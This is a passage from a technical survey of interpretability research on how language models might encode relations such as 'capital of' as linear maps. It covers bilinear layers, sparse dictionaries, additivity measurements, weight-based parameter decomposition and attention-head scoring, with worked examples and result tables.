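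A more serious problem for reading relations from these codes is that different relations can have nearly the same code. The codes for "producer of film" and "writer of film" had a cosine similarity of 0.973, while the matrices themselves had a similarity of only 0.338. Knowing that a relation connects films to people is not enough to get from a film to its producer. A dictionary trained on LREs might similarly capture that the answer is a city, which an ordinary latent can already indicate, but not whether it is the capital or the largest city.

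Takahashi and colleagues could also let the autoencoder change the relation matrices during training. With a frozen language model, the LREs would be fixed, and they may not have such a simple code. Even with joint training, the method was sensitive to one scaling factor. If the factor was too small, all relations got almost the same code, and if it was too large, the codes shrank towards zero.

### Learning maps from pairs

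A dictionary of maps does not have to start from relations that someone has already named. Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, learned one from pairs of related images, such as neighbouring frames of a film. They model the second image as

x₁ = exp(Σ_m c_m Ψ_m) x₀ + noise

Each Ψ_m is a matrix in the dictionary, and c_m is the amount of it that a given pair needs. The matrix exponential turns many tiny steps into one large movement. Training minimises

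½‖x₁ − exp(Σ_m c_m Ψ_m) x₀‖² + (γ/2) Σ_m ‖Ψ_m‖_F² + ζ Σ_m |c_m|

The first term is the error in predicting x₁, the middle term shrinks matrices that are seldom used, and the last keeps the coefficients sparse, as in an SAE. When the method started with nine matrices and was given pairs of nearby points on a sphere, it shrank six of the matrices to almost zero. The paths traced by the other three together covered the sphere. With 16 matrices learned from small patches of video, the method also predicted patches five frames ahead much better than assuming that nothing changes.

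For a language model, the pairs could be (France, Paris), (Japan, Tokyo) and (France, euro), without labels for the relations. Training would have to assign the first two pairs to the same map. Numbers fit the method particularly well, because a single matrix that generates rotations could produce "+1", "+2" and "+3" with different coefficients.

Capitals fit less well, since it is unclear what applying half of "capital of" would mean. Relations with many subjects per answer are also a problem, because a matrix exponential always has an inverse and so cannot send Paris and Lyon to exactly the same vector for France. Adding the matrices inside the exponential also loses their order, which matters because "located in the country" followed by "capital of" is different from the reverse. Culpepper and Olshausen suggest multiplying separate exponentials for transformations whose order matters.

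Learning the maps would also be much slower for a language model. Each step requires an eigendecomposition, which takes time proportional to the dimension raised to a power between 2 and 3. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the video patches had 121, so a step would take roughly 1,100 to 39,000 times as long. *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations* (2010) points out that the search for the coefficients can get stuck in many poor solutions. For images, blurring both frames at first helps to avoid this, but activations have no obvious counterpart to blurring.

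*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits a linear map from the residual stream at an earlier layer to a later one and checks how well the map predicts SAE latents. A good prediction suggests that the model carried the feature forward. If the prediction is poor, the model may have computed the feature between the two layers or transformed it nonlinearly. The method could help find the layers where Paris first appears, but it does not split the map into reusable relations.

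### Could one train a dictionary on LREs?

Nobody appears to have trained a sparse dictionary on LREs taken from a language model. The tensor network of Christ and colleagues is the closest work, but its mixtures are not sparse, and it was not trained on such LREs.

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of data. Even their extended set has only 79 relations, and a dictionary with 79 elements could store each one whole. Training on the Jacobian from each prompt, instead of on the average for each relation, would provide more examples, since thousands of prompts about countries would give thousands of matrices. These would also allow a direct test for an operator, because the same elements should be active for the capitals of France and Japan, and different ones for their currencies. Elements that were active for the same country across relations would indicate entity-specific rules, like the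 MOLT transform for France.

The matrices also have to be comparable. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, earlier work has shown that a relation's linearity varies across models, layers and phrasings. Using one layer for every relation would keep the inputs in the same space, but some relations would have poor LREs at that layer. With several layers, the dictionary's elements might capture differences between layers rather than between relations.

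The usual reconstruction error would be a poor way to judge such a dictionary, because it compares matrices entry by entry and much of an LRE seems to be noise, judging by Hernandez and colleagues' edits. A dictionary could reconstruct this noise well and still miss the directions that separate Paris from Lyon. A better test would apply each reconstructed matrix to real countries, including some left out of training, and penalise differences from the original matrix's answers. A dictionary that passed would still summarise everything between a middle layer and the last one, so it could show that "capital of" and "largest city of" share a map, but not which MLPs or attention heads compute it.

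## Do products of features expose relations?

MOLT has to store a matrix for each transform. A network that multiplies parts of its input together may not need to, because multiplying a country's features by a request's features amounts to applying a matrix to the country's features. If a model works this way, researchers could calculate the matrix for "capital of" from the model's weights and the vector for the request.

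### From a product to a matrix

A bilinear layer computes

y = D((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

W and V each turn the input x into a list of hidden numbers, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D turns the products into the output. Suppose that x = s + r, where s is the vector for a country and r is the vector for a request such as "capital of". Multiplying out gives

y = D(Ws ⊙ Vs) + D(Wr ⊙ Vr) + D(Ws ⊙ Vr + Wr ⊙ Vs)

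Only the last term involves both the country and the request. Multiplying a list entry by entry by Vr is the same as multiplying it by diag(Vr), a matrix with the entries of Vr on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So the last term equals M_r s, where

M_r = D(diag(Vr)W + diag(Wr)V)

For a given request, M_r is the same matrix for every country. Together with D(Wr ⊙ Vr), which corresponds to the constant b_r, it has the form of an LRE. The layer adds D(Ws ⊙ Vs) for a given country regardless of the prompt, much like the enrichment that Geva and colleagues describe.

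For example, in two dimensions, let D be the identity, let W have the rows (1, −1) and (2, 0), and let V have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Let s = (3, 1) represent France and r = (0, ½) represent the request for a capital. Then Wr = (−½, 0) and Vr = (½, ½), so M_r has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. It maps France to (−1, 3) and Japan, at (1, 2), to (−2, 1). The layer's full output for France and the request is (6.75, 9). If we subtract the output for France alone, (8, 6), and the output for the request alone, (−0.25, 0), we again get (−1, 3).

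In this layer, M_r rotates by the angle of r. A request vector of length ½ at 108 degrees therefore gives Paccanaro and Hinton's "+3", and one at 36 degrees gives "+1". The same few weights perform all ten operations on the digits.

France alone produces (8, 6), which is larger than the answer, so a later layer would have to remove it. A network can avoid this if W maps the request to zero and V maps the country to zero, which leaves only D(Ws ⊙ Vr). In the earlier example of 200 countries in 20 dimensions, 20 such products would implement the operator, while a transcoder needed 40 latents, each with a threshold.

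M_r is also linear in r. If a request is a sum of several features, its matrix is the sum of their matrices, which is the mixture of shared basis matrices that Paccanaro and Hinton suggested. r and s can also swap roles, since M_r s = M_s r. Applying a matrix for France to "capital of" gives the same output as applying a matrix for "capital of" to France. So a transform for France, like the one Lindsey and colleagues found, and a transform for "capital of" can describe the same products.

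The Jacobian of a bilinear layer at x is M_x, which equals M_s + M_r. Averaging it over countries, as Hernandez and colleagues do, gives M_r plus the average of M_s. That average is the same for every relation, so subtracting the averaged Jacobian for "currency of" from the one for "capital of" would remove it. This is exact for a single bilinear layer, but an LRE covers many layers with attention and normalisation between them.

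### Bilinear layers in trained networks

Many open language models already have MLPs close to this form. Their SwiGLU layers multiply two lists in the same way but first pass one of them through a smooth nonlinear function. *Weight-based Decomposition* credits Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that layers without that function would be easier to interpret. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained models with such layers and measured how the change affects the loss. The table gives the losses of six-layer models trained on children's stories. ReGLU uses a ReLU in place of the smooth function.

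| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), by phasing out the nonlinear function over 120 million tokens of further training and then training on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function and had the same extra training, and the gap was still closing. Removing the function therefore seems to worsen the performance of small models only slightly.

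To get M_r, one fixes the request. Pearce and colleagues instead fix an output direction u, such as the one for "this digit is a 5", and look for the inputs that produce it. The output along u is xᵀQx, where

Q = Wᵀ diag(Dᵀu) V

Q and M_r are two ways of slicing the same three-way array of weights, an order-3 tensor like the one Christ and colleagues fitted to LREs. Because x appears on both sides of Q, only the symmetric part of Q affects the result, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular eigenvectors p_i with eigenvalues λ_i:

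xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (p_i·x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern that contributes according to the square of its match with the input. In classifiers of handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit and were similar across training runs. In one test, the correct label depended on whether an image resembled a particular "1" or its negative, and this rule was visible in the top eigenvector, which was computed from the weights alone.

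The language example that comes closest to a relation is negation. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of a bilinear layer in the children's story model, and picked out, as a good example, an output latent that fires on words like "not" and promotes words like "good". Input latents for negative sentiment interact strongly with input latents for negation, but neither kind has much effect without the other. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. One would expect such a pair from any product of two features, because

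ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

These two eigenvectors alone predicted the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall, and 0.76 on the inputs where the latent was active.

This is a very small relation operator. With "not" present, "bad" leads to "good", and a second output latent pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction handles "good" leading to "bad". The two output directions lie almost on one line, so the map has a rank of about one. Finding "capital of" this way would mean choosing the output direction for Paris, looking for a product of France and "capital", and starting again for Tokyo. Calculating M_r would give all the capitals at once, but Pearce and colleagues did not try this for any relation.

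Their results for other latents suggest that products are often simple. In three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors predicted most output latents with a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the latent fired. However, the SAE has to be well trained. At one layer of a model with 335 million parameters, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as one trained much longer and still obscure the products that the layer computes.

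### Why adding two inputs is not enough

Computer vision researchers had argued for multiplication much earlier. *Learning to relate images* (Memisevic, 2011) reviews ways to learn how two images are related, such as one being a shifted copy of the other, regardless of what the images show. If an ordinary autoencoder were trained on the two images side by side, each latent would add up evidence from both, so its input would depend on what is in the images as much as on the shift.

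Suppose each image has four pixels in a row, one of them lit. The first image is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 0), a shift of one place. A detector that adds up pixels must weight them all equally to work wherever the light is, so it gets 1 + 1 = 2. It also gets 2 when the second image is (0, 0, 1, 0), a shift of two. If the detector instead multiplies each pixel in the first image by its right-hand neighbour in the second and adds the products, it gets 1 for a shift of one and 0 for a shift of two.

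Applying a threshold to the sum helps a little. A latent could then fire only when the first pixel is lit in the first image and the second pixel is lit in the second, but each position would need its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table. Squaring the sum works better, because (a + b)² contains the product term 2ab. Memisevic shows that models that square their sums learn nearly the same thing as models that multiply. An ordinary MLP can similarly approximate products through its nonlinear function, so the argument rules out plain sums but not standard networks.

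A gated autoencoder multiplies explicitly. It takes two vectors x and y and computes latents z for the relation between them, then uses x and z to predict y:

z_k = Σ_{i,j} w_ijk x_i y_j

y_j ≈ Σ_{i,k} w_ijk x_i z_k

Once z is fixed, the prediction is a matrix times x, and each latent z_k contributes its own matrix to the mixture. The model thus learns a dictionary of maps from pairs, without labels for the relations. In one demonstration, a closely related model trained on shifted patterns of random dots inferred the shift from one pair of images and applied it to a new image. The equivalent test for a language model would be to infer z from France and Paris, apply it to Japan, and see whether the result is Tokyo.

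With 1,000 latents and GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, there would be about 17 billion weights, which is a practical obstacle. Memisevic describes the common remedy of writing w_ijk as a sum of products of three smaller arrays. With 4,096 terms in that sum, the model would need only about 38 million weights.

### Products within one activation

A gated autoencoder uses products to relate two vectors. Several recent dictionaries also use products, but they are trained to reconstruct a single activation. Their products describe which parts of that activation occur together, whereas the products in a layer that multiplies features describe how the layer's input becomes its output. If an activation represents France, a request for a capital and Paris, such a dictionary could represent Paris as what appears when the other two are present, without showing how the model computed it.

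Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual SAE encoder and add products to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂ C₂((Uᵀz) ⊙ (Uᵀz)) + λ₃ C₃((Uᵀz) ⊙ (Uᵀz) ⊙ (Uᵀz))

Az is the ordinary sum of decoder directions. The other terms add a direction for each pair and each triple of active latents. Storing these directions separately would take far too many parameters, so U first reduces the code z to 64 numbers, which all pairs and triples share. On GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add only about 3% to the dictionary's parameters. The main example is "Starbucks", where latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active and their product adds a direction for the brand.

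Koromilas and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, with three sparsity rules. Reconstruction error was about the same as for ordinary SAEs. When a single latent was used to classify texts by properties such as language, topic or sentiment, the average F1 score was about eight percentage points higher. The gain was large on GPT-2 (67.1 to 77.9 with TopK) but small on Gemma (67.7 to 68.4).

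Fixing one latent in this decoder does give a matrix, by the same algebra as in a bilinear layer. If latent c has activation z_c and u_c is its row in U, its products with the other latents z′ contribute

2λ₂ z_c C₂ diag(u_c) Uᵀz′

A latent for "capital" therefore has its own map of rank up to 64, roughly the size of Hernandez and colleagues' edits for "capital of". But this map turns the other latents into a correction of the same activation. Unlike a transcoder, PolySAE does not have to predict a later activation, so the map does not act as a relation operator.

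The evidence that the products capture meaning is mixed. A product's strength has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two latents fire together. Koromilas and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE latents. However, covariance is calculated from the latents' joint activity, so we would expect it to track co-occurrence, whereas a product's strength comes from the decoder's weights. Koromilas and colleagues also had a language model rate 70,000 pairs, and 8,550 of them (12%) scored above 0.9 for how well the product matched a combination of the two latents' meanings.

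The steering test also leaves open whether the products themselves affect the model. Koromilas and colleagues added the sum of two latents' directions, d_i + d_j, to GPT-2's activations to evoke a combined concept, such as Canada and oil for the Keystone pipeline. With PolySAE's directions, the intended word ranked higher than without steering in 71% of 324 cases, and PolySAE beat an ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 concepts. This shows that training with products improved the ordinary directions, but the edit itself included no product term.

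Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes it possible to compare the contributions of sums and products directly. The method adds two corrections to an SAE's reconstruction. One is another weighted sum of latents. The other uses a vector v_i for each latent and adds up products over all pairs:

Σ_{i<j} (f_i v_i) ⊙ (f_j v_j)

A further linear layer turns the result into a correction to the activation. Claflin trained this on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 50,000 latents. Training the SAE and the corrections together reduced reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with the SAE alone. An earlier version, which added the corrections to a finished SAE, reduced error by 23.4%, and the products made up only 4.5% of the correction. In the jointly trained version, the linear correction alone removed 50.9% of the divergence from the model's original predictions, the products alone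 removed 8.6%, and both together removed 51.9%. The linear correction could therefore fix nearly all of what the products fixed, and Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE might learn some of it too.

Claflin also looked for a product that affects the output. A second SAE split the correction into 7,500 latents, and the one most sensitive to the combination of formality and emotion changed the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because the latent was chosen from so many. Such latents were also hard to interpret from the texts on which they fired most strongly, which mostly turned up "that" and punctuation. Formality with emotion is also a combination of two properties of one text, not a map from one thing to another.

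Bilinear autoencoders put the products in the encoder. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent multiplies two readings of the activation, (l_i·x)(r_i·x), and the dictionary rebuilds xxᵀ, the table of every entry of x times every other entry. The table is too large to write out for each token, but the squared error can be computed without it:

fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + (x·x)²

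Here f is the list of latent activations and B contains the latents' weights. The table loses the sign of x, because −x produces the same table. *Learning to encode motion using spatio-temporal synchrony* (2013), which continues the work on gated autoencoders, notes the same loss in encoders that multiply two images' responses.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), a latent can combine several squared readings, so its dictionary element W_i is a symmetric matrix of higher rank. On Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters), these combined latents reconstructed activations better than latents with one squared reading each. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of them. One fires on years, another separates "for" in "for instance" from other uses of the word, and a third distinguishes "in" before a time from "in" before a place. Between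 dictionaries trained with different sparsity penalties, only 15% to 50% of the individual latents' structure matched, but the spaces the latents covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether removing a latent changes what the model does.

The autoencoder uses these matrices to detect shapes, although they have the form of maps. A latent computes xᵀW_i x, a single number that is high when the activation x lies in a certain curved region. Such a latent could contain an operator if W_i were the sum, over all countries, of the outer product of each country's direction with its capital's direction. The latent would then fire when France and Paris are both in the activation, but not when France and Tokyo are. It would check the relation, much like the concordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found, and its matrix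 would contain the map from countries to capitals. However, if countries and capitals took up 20 dimensions each, the matrix would need a rank of 40, and Dooms and colleagues report nothing like it. If the autoencoder instead reconstructed xyᵀ, with y taken from a later layer, the method would return to Memisevic's problem of relating two vectors.

### How much do latents interact?

Claflin's results suggest that sums of features account for most of what is in an activation. They are weaker evidence about how the model uses the activation, since later layers can multiply features that a dictionary correctly adds. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much features interact in their effect on the model's output. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE latents at one layer and position, removed random subsets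 of them, and recorded how the output changed. They then tried to predict each change by adding up a separate effect for each latent. The additivity residual is the share of the variance in these changes that the sum fails to predict, and it is zero if the latents never interact.

The tests covered six behaviours, such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts, in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across these 18 settings, the typical residual was between about 0.015 and 0.08. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved predictions in all 18 and raised their average rank correlation with the real effects from 0.978 to 0.996. The latents also combined more additively than random mixtures of the same contributions, so by this measure the SAEs had found better units than random mixing produces.

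A small residual is limited evidence against products, because an additive model can explain most of the variance that a product creates. Suppose that the output rises by 1 if a France latent and a "capital" latent are both present, and otherwise stays at 0. The best additive model predicts −¼ with neither latent, ¼ with either one alone and ¾ with both. This explains two-thirds of the variance across the four cases, so even a pure product leaves a residual of only one-third. Fourteen other latents with additive effects would reduce that share further.

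Recalling facts was less additive than agreement or copying in all three models, and much less so in early layers.

| Model | Residual for facts, early layer | Residual for facts, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.172 | 0.076 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.092 |

This decline is expected if the model computes the answer between these layers. Once Paris is in the activation, a latent for Paris can raise the score of "Paris" on its own. But part of the decline occurs because fewer layers remain to create interactions, and random mixtures of latents also became more additive with depth. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, pairs accounted for slightly less than half of the residual, so the interactions there are more complicated than a single product of country and request.

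Adding latents to a model is riskier than removing them. Ma and colleagues switched on combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama and measured accuracy on exam questions. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Someone who steers with a "France" latent and a "capital" latent together therefore can't assume that their effects will add up.

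The study can detect that two latents interact, but not whether the interaction follows a rule. It fits new coefficients for every prompt, so the coefficient for France and "capital" is fitted separately from the one for Japan and "capital". Its latents also share one token position, but the request for a capital is often at a different token from the country, so attention has to combine them. Finding an operator this way would require estimating M_r from the interactions on some countries' prompts and using it to predict the interactions for countries left out.

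## Does decomposing the weights find relations that activation dictionaries miss?

Nearly all the dictionaries described so far are fit to activations. But if a model has an operator for "capital of", that operator is in the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. The activations contain only what the weights produced for the countries in the prompts. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into simple parts, only a few of which the model needs for any one input.

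### Features of the data and features of the model

A thought experiment from an online forum shows how an activation dictionary could mislead. Imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these numbers and have no variable for "giraffe". But an SAE trained on their activations would probably learn a latent for giraffes and another for elephants, because users request these animals. A larger SAE might add one for fat giraffes. These latents accurately describe what users request but give a misleading picture of how the network draws it. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the later layers would draw one even if the training data contained no unicorns.

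*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation seems likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may not be the features the model computes with. An SAE might have features for France, Japan and Paris because texts mention them, while the relation operator uses a smaller set of coordinates shared by all countries, like the 20 dimensions in the earlier example.

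The analogy has limits. A reply in the forum discussion points out that the imaginary network only draws, while a language model handles a huge number of tasks, roughly one at a time. An SAE with little room for each task might learn the fifty shared variables instead of a thousand animals. SAEs also seem to pick up more than the statistics of text. When researchers trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with randomised weights, most latents had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on single tokens. The argument is still a reason to look at the weights as well, though a defender of the post agrees in the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that it is "not a knockdown argument".

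### Splitting a weight matrix

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of components. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. For example, removing the components for Korean grammar should not change the answer to a prompt about the capital of France.

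A component of this kind takes up as much memory as the whole network, so the method is hard to scale. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

The next step is to find out which pieces an input needs. A second network, trained at the same time, gives each piece a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means that one should be able to remove the piece, and an importance of 1 means that it has to stay. Training checks these values by multiplying each piece by a random mask m_c:

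m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) ξ_c

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

Here ξ_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can be absent, whole or anything in between. The loss then has three main parts:

D(original output, output with W′) + λ₁ Σ_c |g_c|^p + λ₂ ‖W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ‖²

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, the second penalises importance, and the third keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix.

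Applying random masks is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Two pieces might cancel each other out, in which case removing both would leave the answer unchanged, but removing only one would make the answer worse. A random mask will often reduce one more than the other, and the resulting loss pushes training towards marking both as important.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) makes the test even harder. Alongside the random masks, it uses gradient ascent to find masks that do as much damage as possible. The masks can also remove whatever part of W the pieces fail to cover. The method also penalizes frequently used pieces, because one piece can otherwise end up doing two unrelated jobs.

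### When the pieces add up to an operator

Each piece is a rank-one map, like a transcoder latent, and it reads along v_c and writes along u_c. It differs from a latent in that it is part of one of the model's own weight matrices and that its importance can depend on more than the input's component along v_c.

Suppose that a group G of pieces is important whenever a prompt asks for a capital, whichever country it names. Together they apply the matrix

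W_G = Σ_{c∈G} u_c v_cᵀ

W_G would be a candidate for the relation operator, or at least for one layer's share of it. Unlike a MOLT transform, it would be part of the model's own weights.

The masks also help with the lookup-table problem. Take the 200 countries in 20 dimensions again, and consider only the matrix W that maps countries to capitals. A table could have one piece per country, W s_i s_iᵀ, where each s_i has length 1. For France, the French piece alone gives W s_France, which is correct. But if the other pieces count as unimportant, a mask is free to switch on Japan's. If the two countries' vectors have a dot product of 0.5, the output becomes

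W s_France + ½ W s_Japan

or Paris plus half of Tokyo. With 200 vectors in 20 dimensions, such overlaps are unavoidable, so the table fails. Twenty shared pieces pass, because all of them are important for a typical country and there is nothing left to switch on.

This protection disappears if the countries' vectors are at right angles. Switching on Japan's piece then adds nothing to the output for France. The 200 pieces together have the same effect on every country as the operator, so the table and the operator are two descriptions of the same matrix. The importance penalty is lower for the table because each country needs only one piece.

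Results from toy models are consistent with this reasoning. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe a network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix, and expands them again. The inputs are orthogonal before compression, and the decomposition finds one piece per input in the first matrix. The inputs have to overlap in two dimensions, and the decomposition finds two pieces in the identity matrix that are active on every input and together form the identity. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports the same pattern at a larger scale. In toy networks with two and three MLP layers, 50 and 51 pieces respectively, drawn from all the layers' output matrices, were active together on every input. The paper treats the 50 pieces in the two-layer network as a single identity map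 of rank 50.

Both of these maps are the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The toy results show that the method can find a shared high-rank map and that the map can be spread over several layers, but not that the method can find one that maps countries to capitals.

### Pronouns in a small language model

The first pieces found in language models were closer to concepts than to relations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 Small and found pieces for "golf" and "basketball". A piece for basketball would stand for an answer to a relation such as "plays the sport of", not for the relation itself.

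Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 per token. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. This is a considerable drop in performance, since the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

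When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, the pieces from weight decomposition raised the loss less than transcoder latents did at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active elements. The advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives. A second comparison is more relevant to lookup tables. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost every available latent, splitting broad latents into narrower ones.

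The closest thing to a relation in this model is a word's gender. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues narrowed the pieces needed for this prediction down to 150. The strongest path begins in the first MLP, at "princess", with a piece that is also active on female names. Attention in the last layer carries the information to "lost", where another piece promotes "her". Removing that piece changed the prediction to "his". A second path begins at the verb and promotes pronouns in general.

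For "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 pieces reappeared, including the path from the verb. The path that carries femaleness did not, and other pieces connected "prince" to "his". Those pieces seem to provide a default, since running the princess prompt with only the six main pieces from the prince prompt also gave "his". So the part that leads the model to predict a pronoun is shared, while each gender has its own route, as expected if the model selects attributes. The six main pieces for "princess" also gave "her" for "lady", much as an SAE latent for women might activate on both words.

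On their own, those six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when other pieces selected by gradient ascent were also switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005. Even with the set of 150, it fell to 0.443 in the same test. A short path from France to Paris could similarly reproduce the answer while leaving out most of what stops the model from giving a different one.

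### Two abbreviations from Python

Vigouroux and Sharkey came closer to factual recall by decomposing only what a model needs for a few chosen prompts. They put everything else into one catch-all part per matrix. This part stays in place on ordinary text, but the masks can remove it on the chosen prompts, so the other parts have to produce the answer without it.

The prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". One could call the relation "usual abbreviation of". Decomposing the weights of a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings yielded 248 pieces that mattered for these prompts. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas, and the rest for both. Removing the pieces for one library erased its abbreviation with almost no effect on other text.

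They then edited two pairs of pieces in one layer, the only pairs they tried. In each pair, they swapped the write directions of the numpy and pandas pieces and left the read directions unchanged. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code. Its predictions on most other tokens hardly changed, even where it had predicted "np" for unrelated reasons. This is stronger evidence than removal, because the edit changed each answer to a specific answer they had predicted in advance.

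The result has shared pieces for the request and separate pieces for each answer, which is consistent with a table, but two prompts aren't enough to distinguish a table from an operator. Any linear map, restricted to two inputs that point in different directions, is a sum of two rank-one pieces, one for each input. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a toy network on a single input, they likewise found only a rank-one slice of the identity. With three inputs, they found all of it. Finding an operator for "capital of" with 68 directions would require prompts about at least 68 countries.

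### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features*, another 2026 attempt to decompose a language model's weights, may be easier to scale than *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It trains a sparse dictionary on activations and uses the dictionary's latents to switch the rank-one pieces of a weight matrix on and off. It compares the pieces' combined output with that matrix's output instead of with the model's final prediction, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep model.

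The table shows how often a language model judge picked out the one example that did not belong to a piece. Random guessing would score 0.20. The tests cover one matrix per model.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces gated by activation latents | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, read as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

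On Qwen, removing the pieces linked to an output feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces. The ratio was 2.5 for transcoders and 0.9 for Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is slightly worse than random.

These gains come with drawbacks for studying relations. The gates come from an activation dictionary, so the earlier concern about giraffes applies here too. The method also omits the masks, because adding the objectives that use them had mixed or negative effects. Without masks, a general map can split into one piece per country.

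In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the method finds a piece of the MLP's first matrix that is active in contexts that mention NBC, ABC or Fox. It interacts strongly with a piece of the second matrix that writes to features for news in general. This resembles the relation between a company and its industry, but several names map to the same output, so one write direction is enough to produce it.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites weight matrices as units with few connections on either side, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. At equal fidelity, its circuits had a better trade-off between cost and quality than those from learned sparse replacements. One variant recovers useful units from the weights without using any data. If this result holds up, it answers the concern that a dictionary merely reflects its training text.

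### Reading capitals from attention heads

The most direct evidence about capitals comes from a method that doesn't learn a decomposition. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use the heads that the model already has. They take W_VO, the matrix that a head applies to what it fetches (W_OV in the attribution graphs), and place it between the embedding matrix E, which gives each token its first vector, and the unembedding matrix U, which turns a vector into scores for tokens:

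M = E W_VO U

The entry in the row for France and the column for Paris measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs in which the right answer is among the ten highest entries in its row (25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%. Calculating the score does not require running the model.

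They scored 20 relations in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for capitals correlated at 0.85 with what the heads actually promoted when the model read about a country, but the correlation for a company's products was only 0.46. To test causality, they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. The difference was large in Pythia 12B.

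| Relation | Accuracy of the full model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Object to category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

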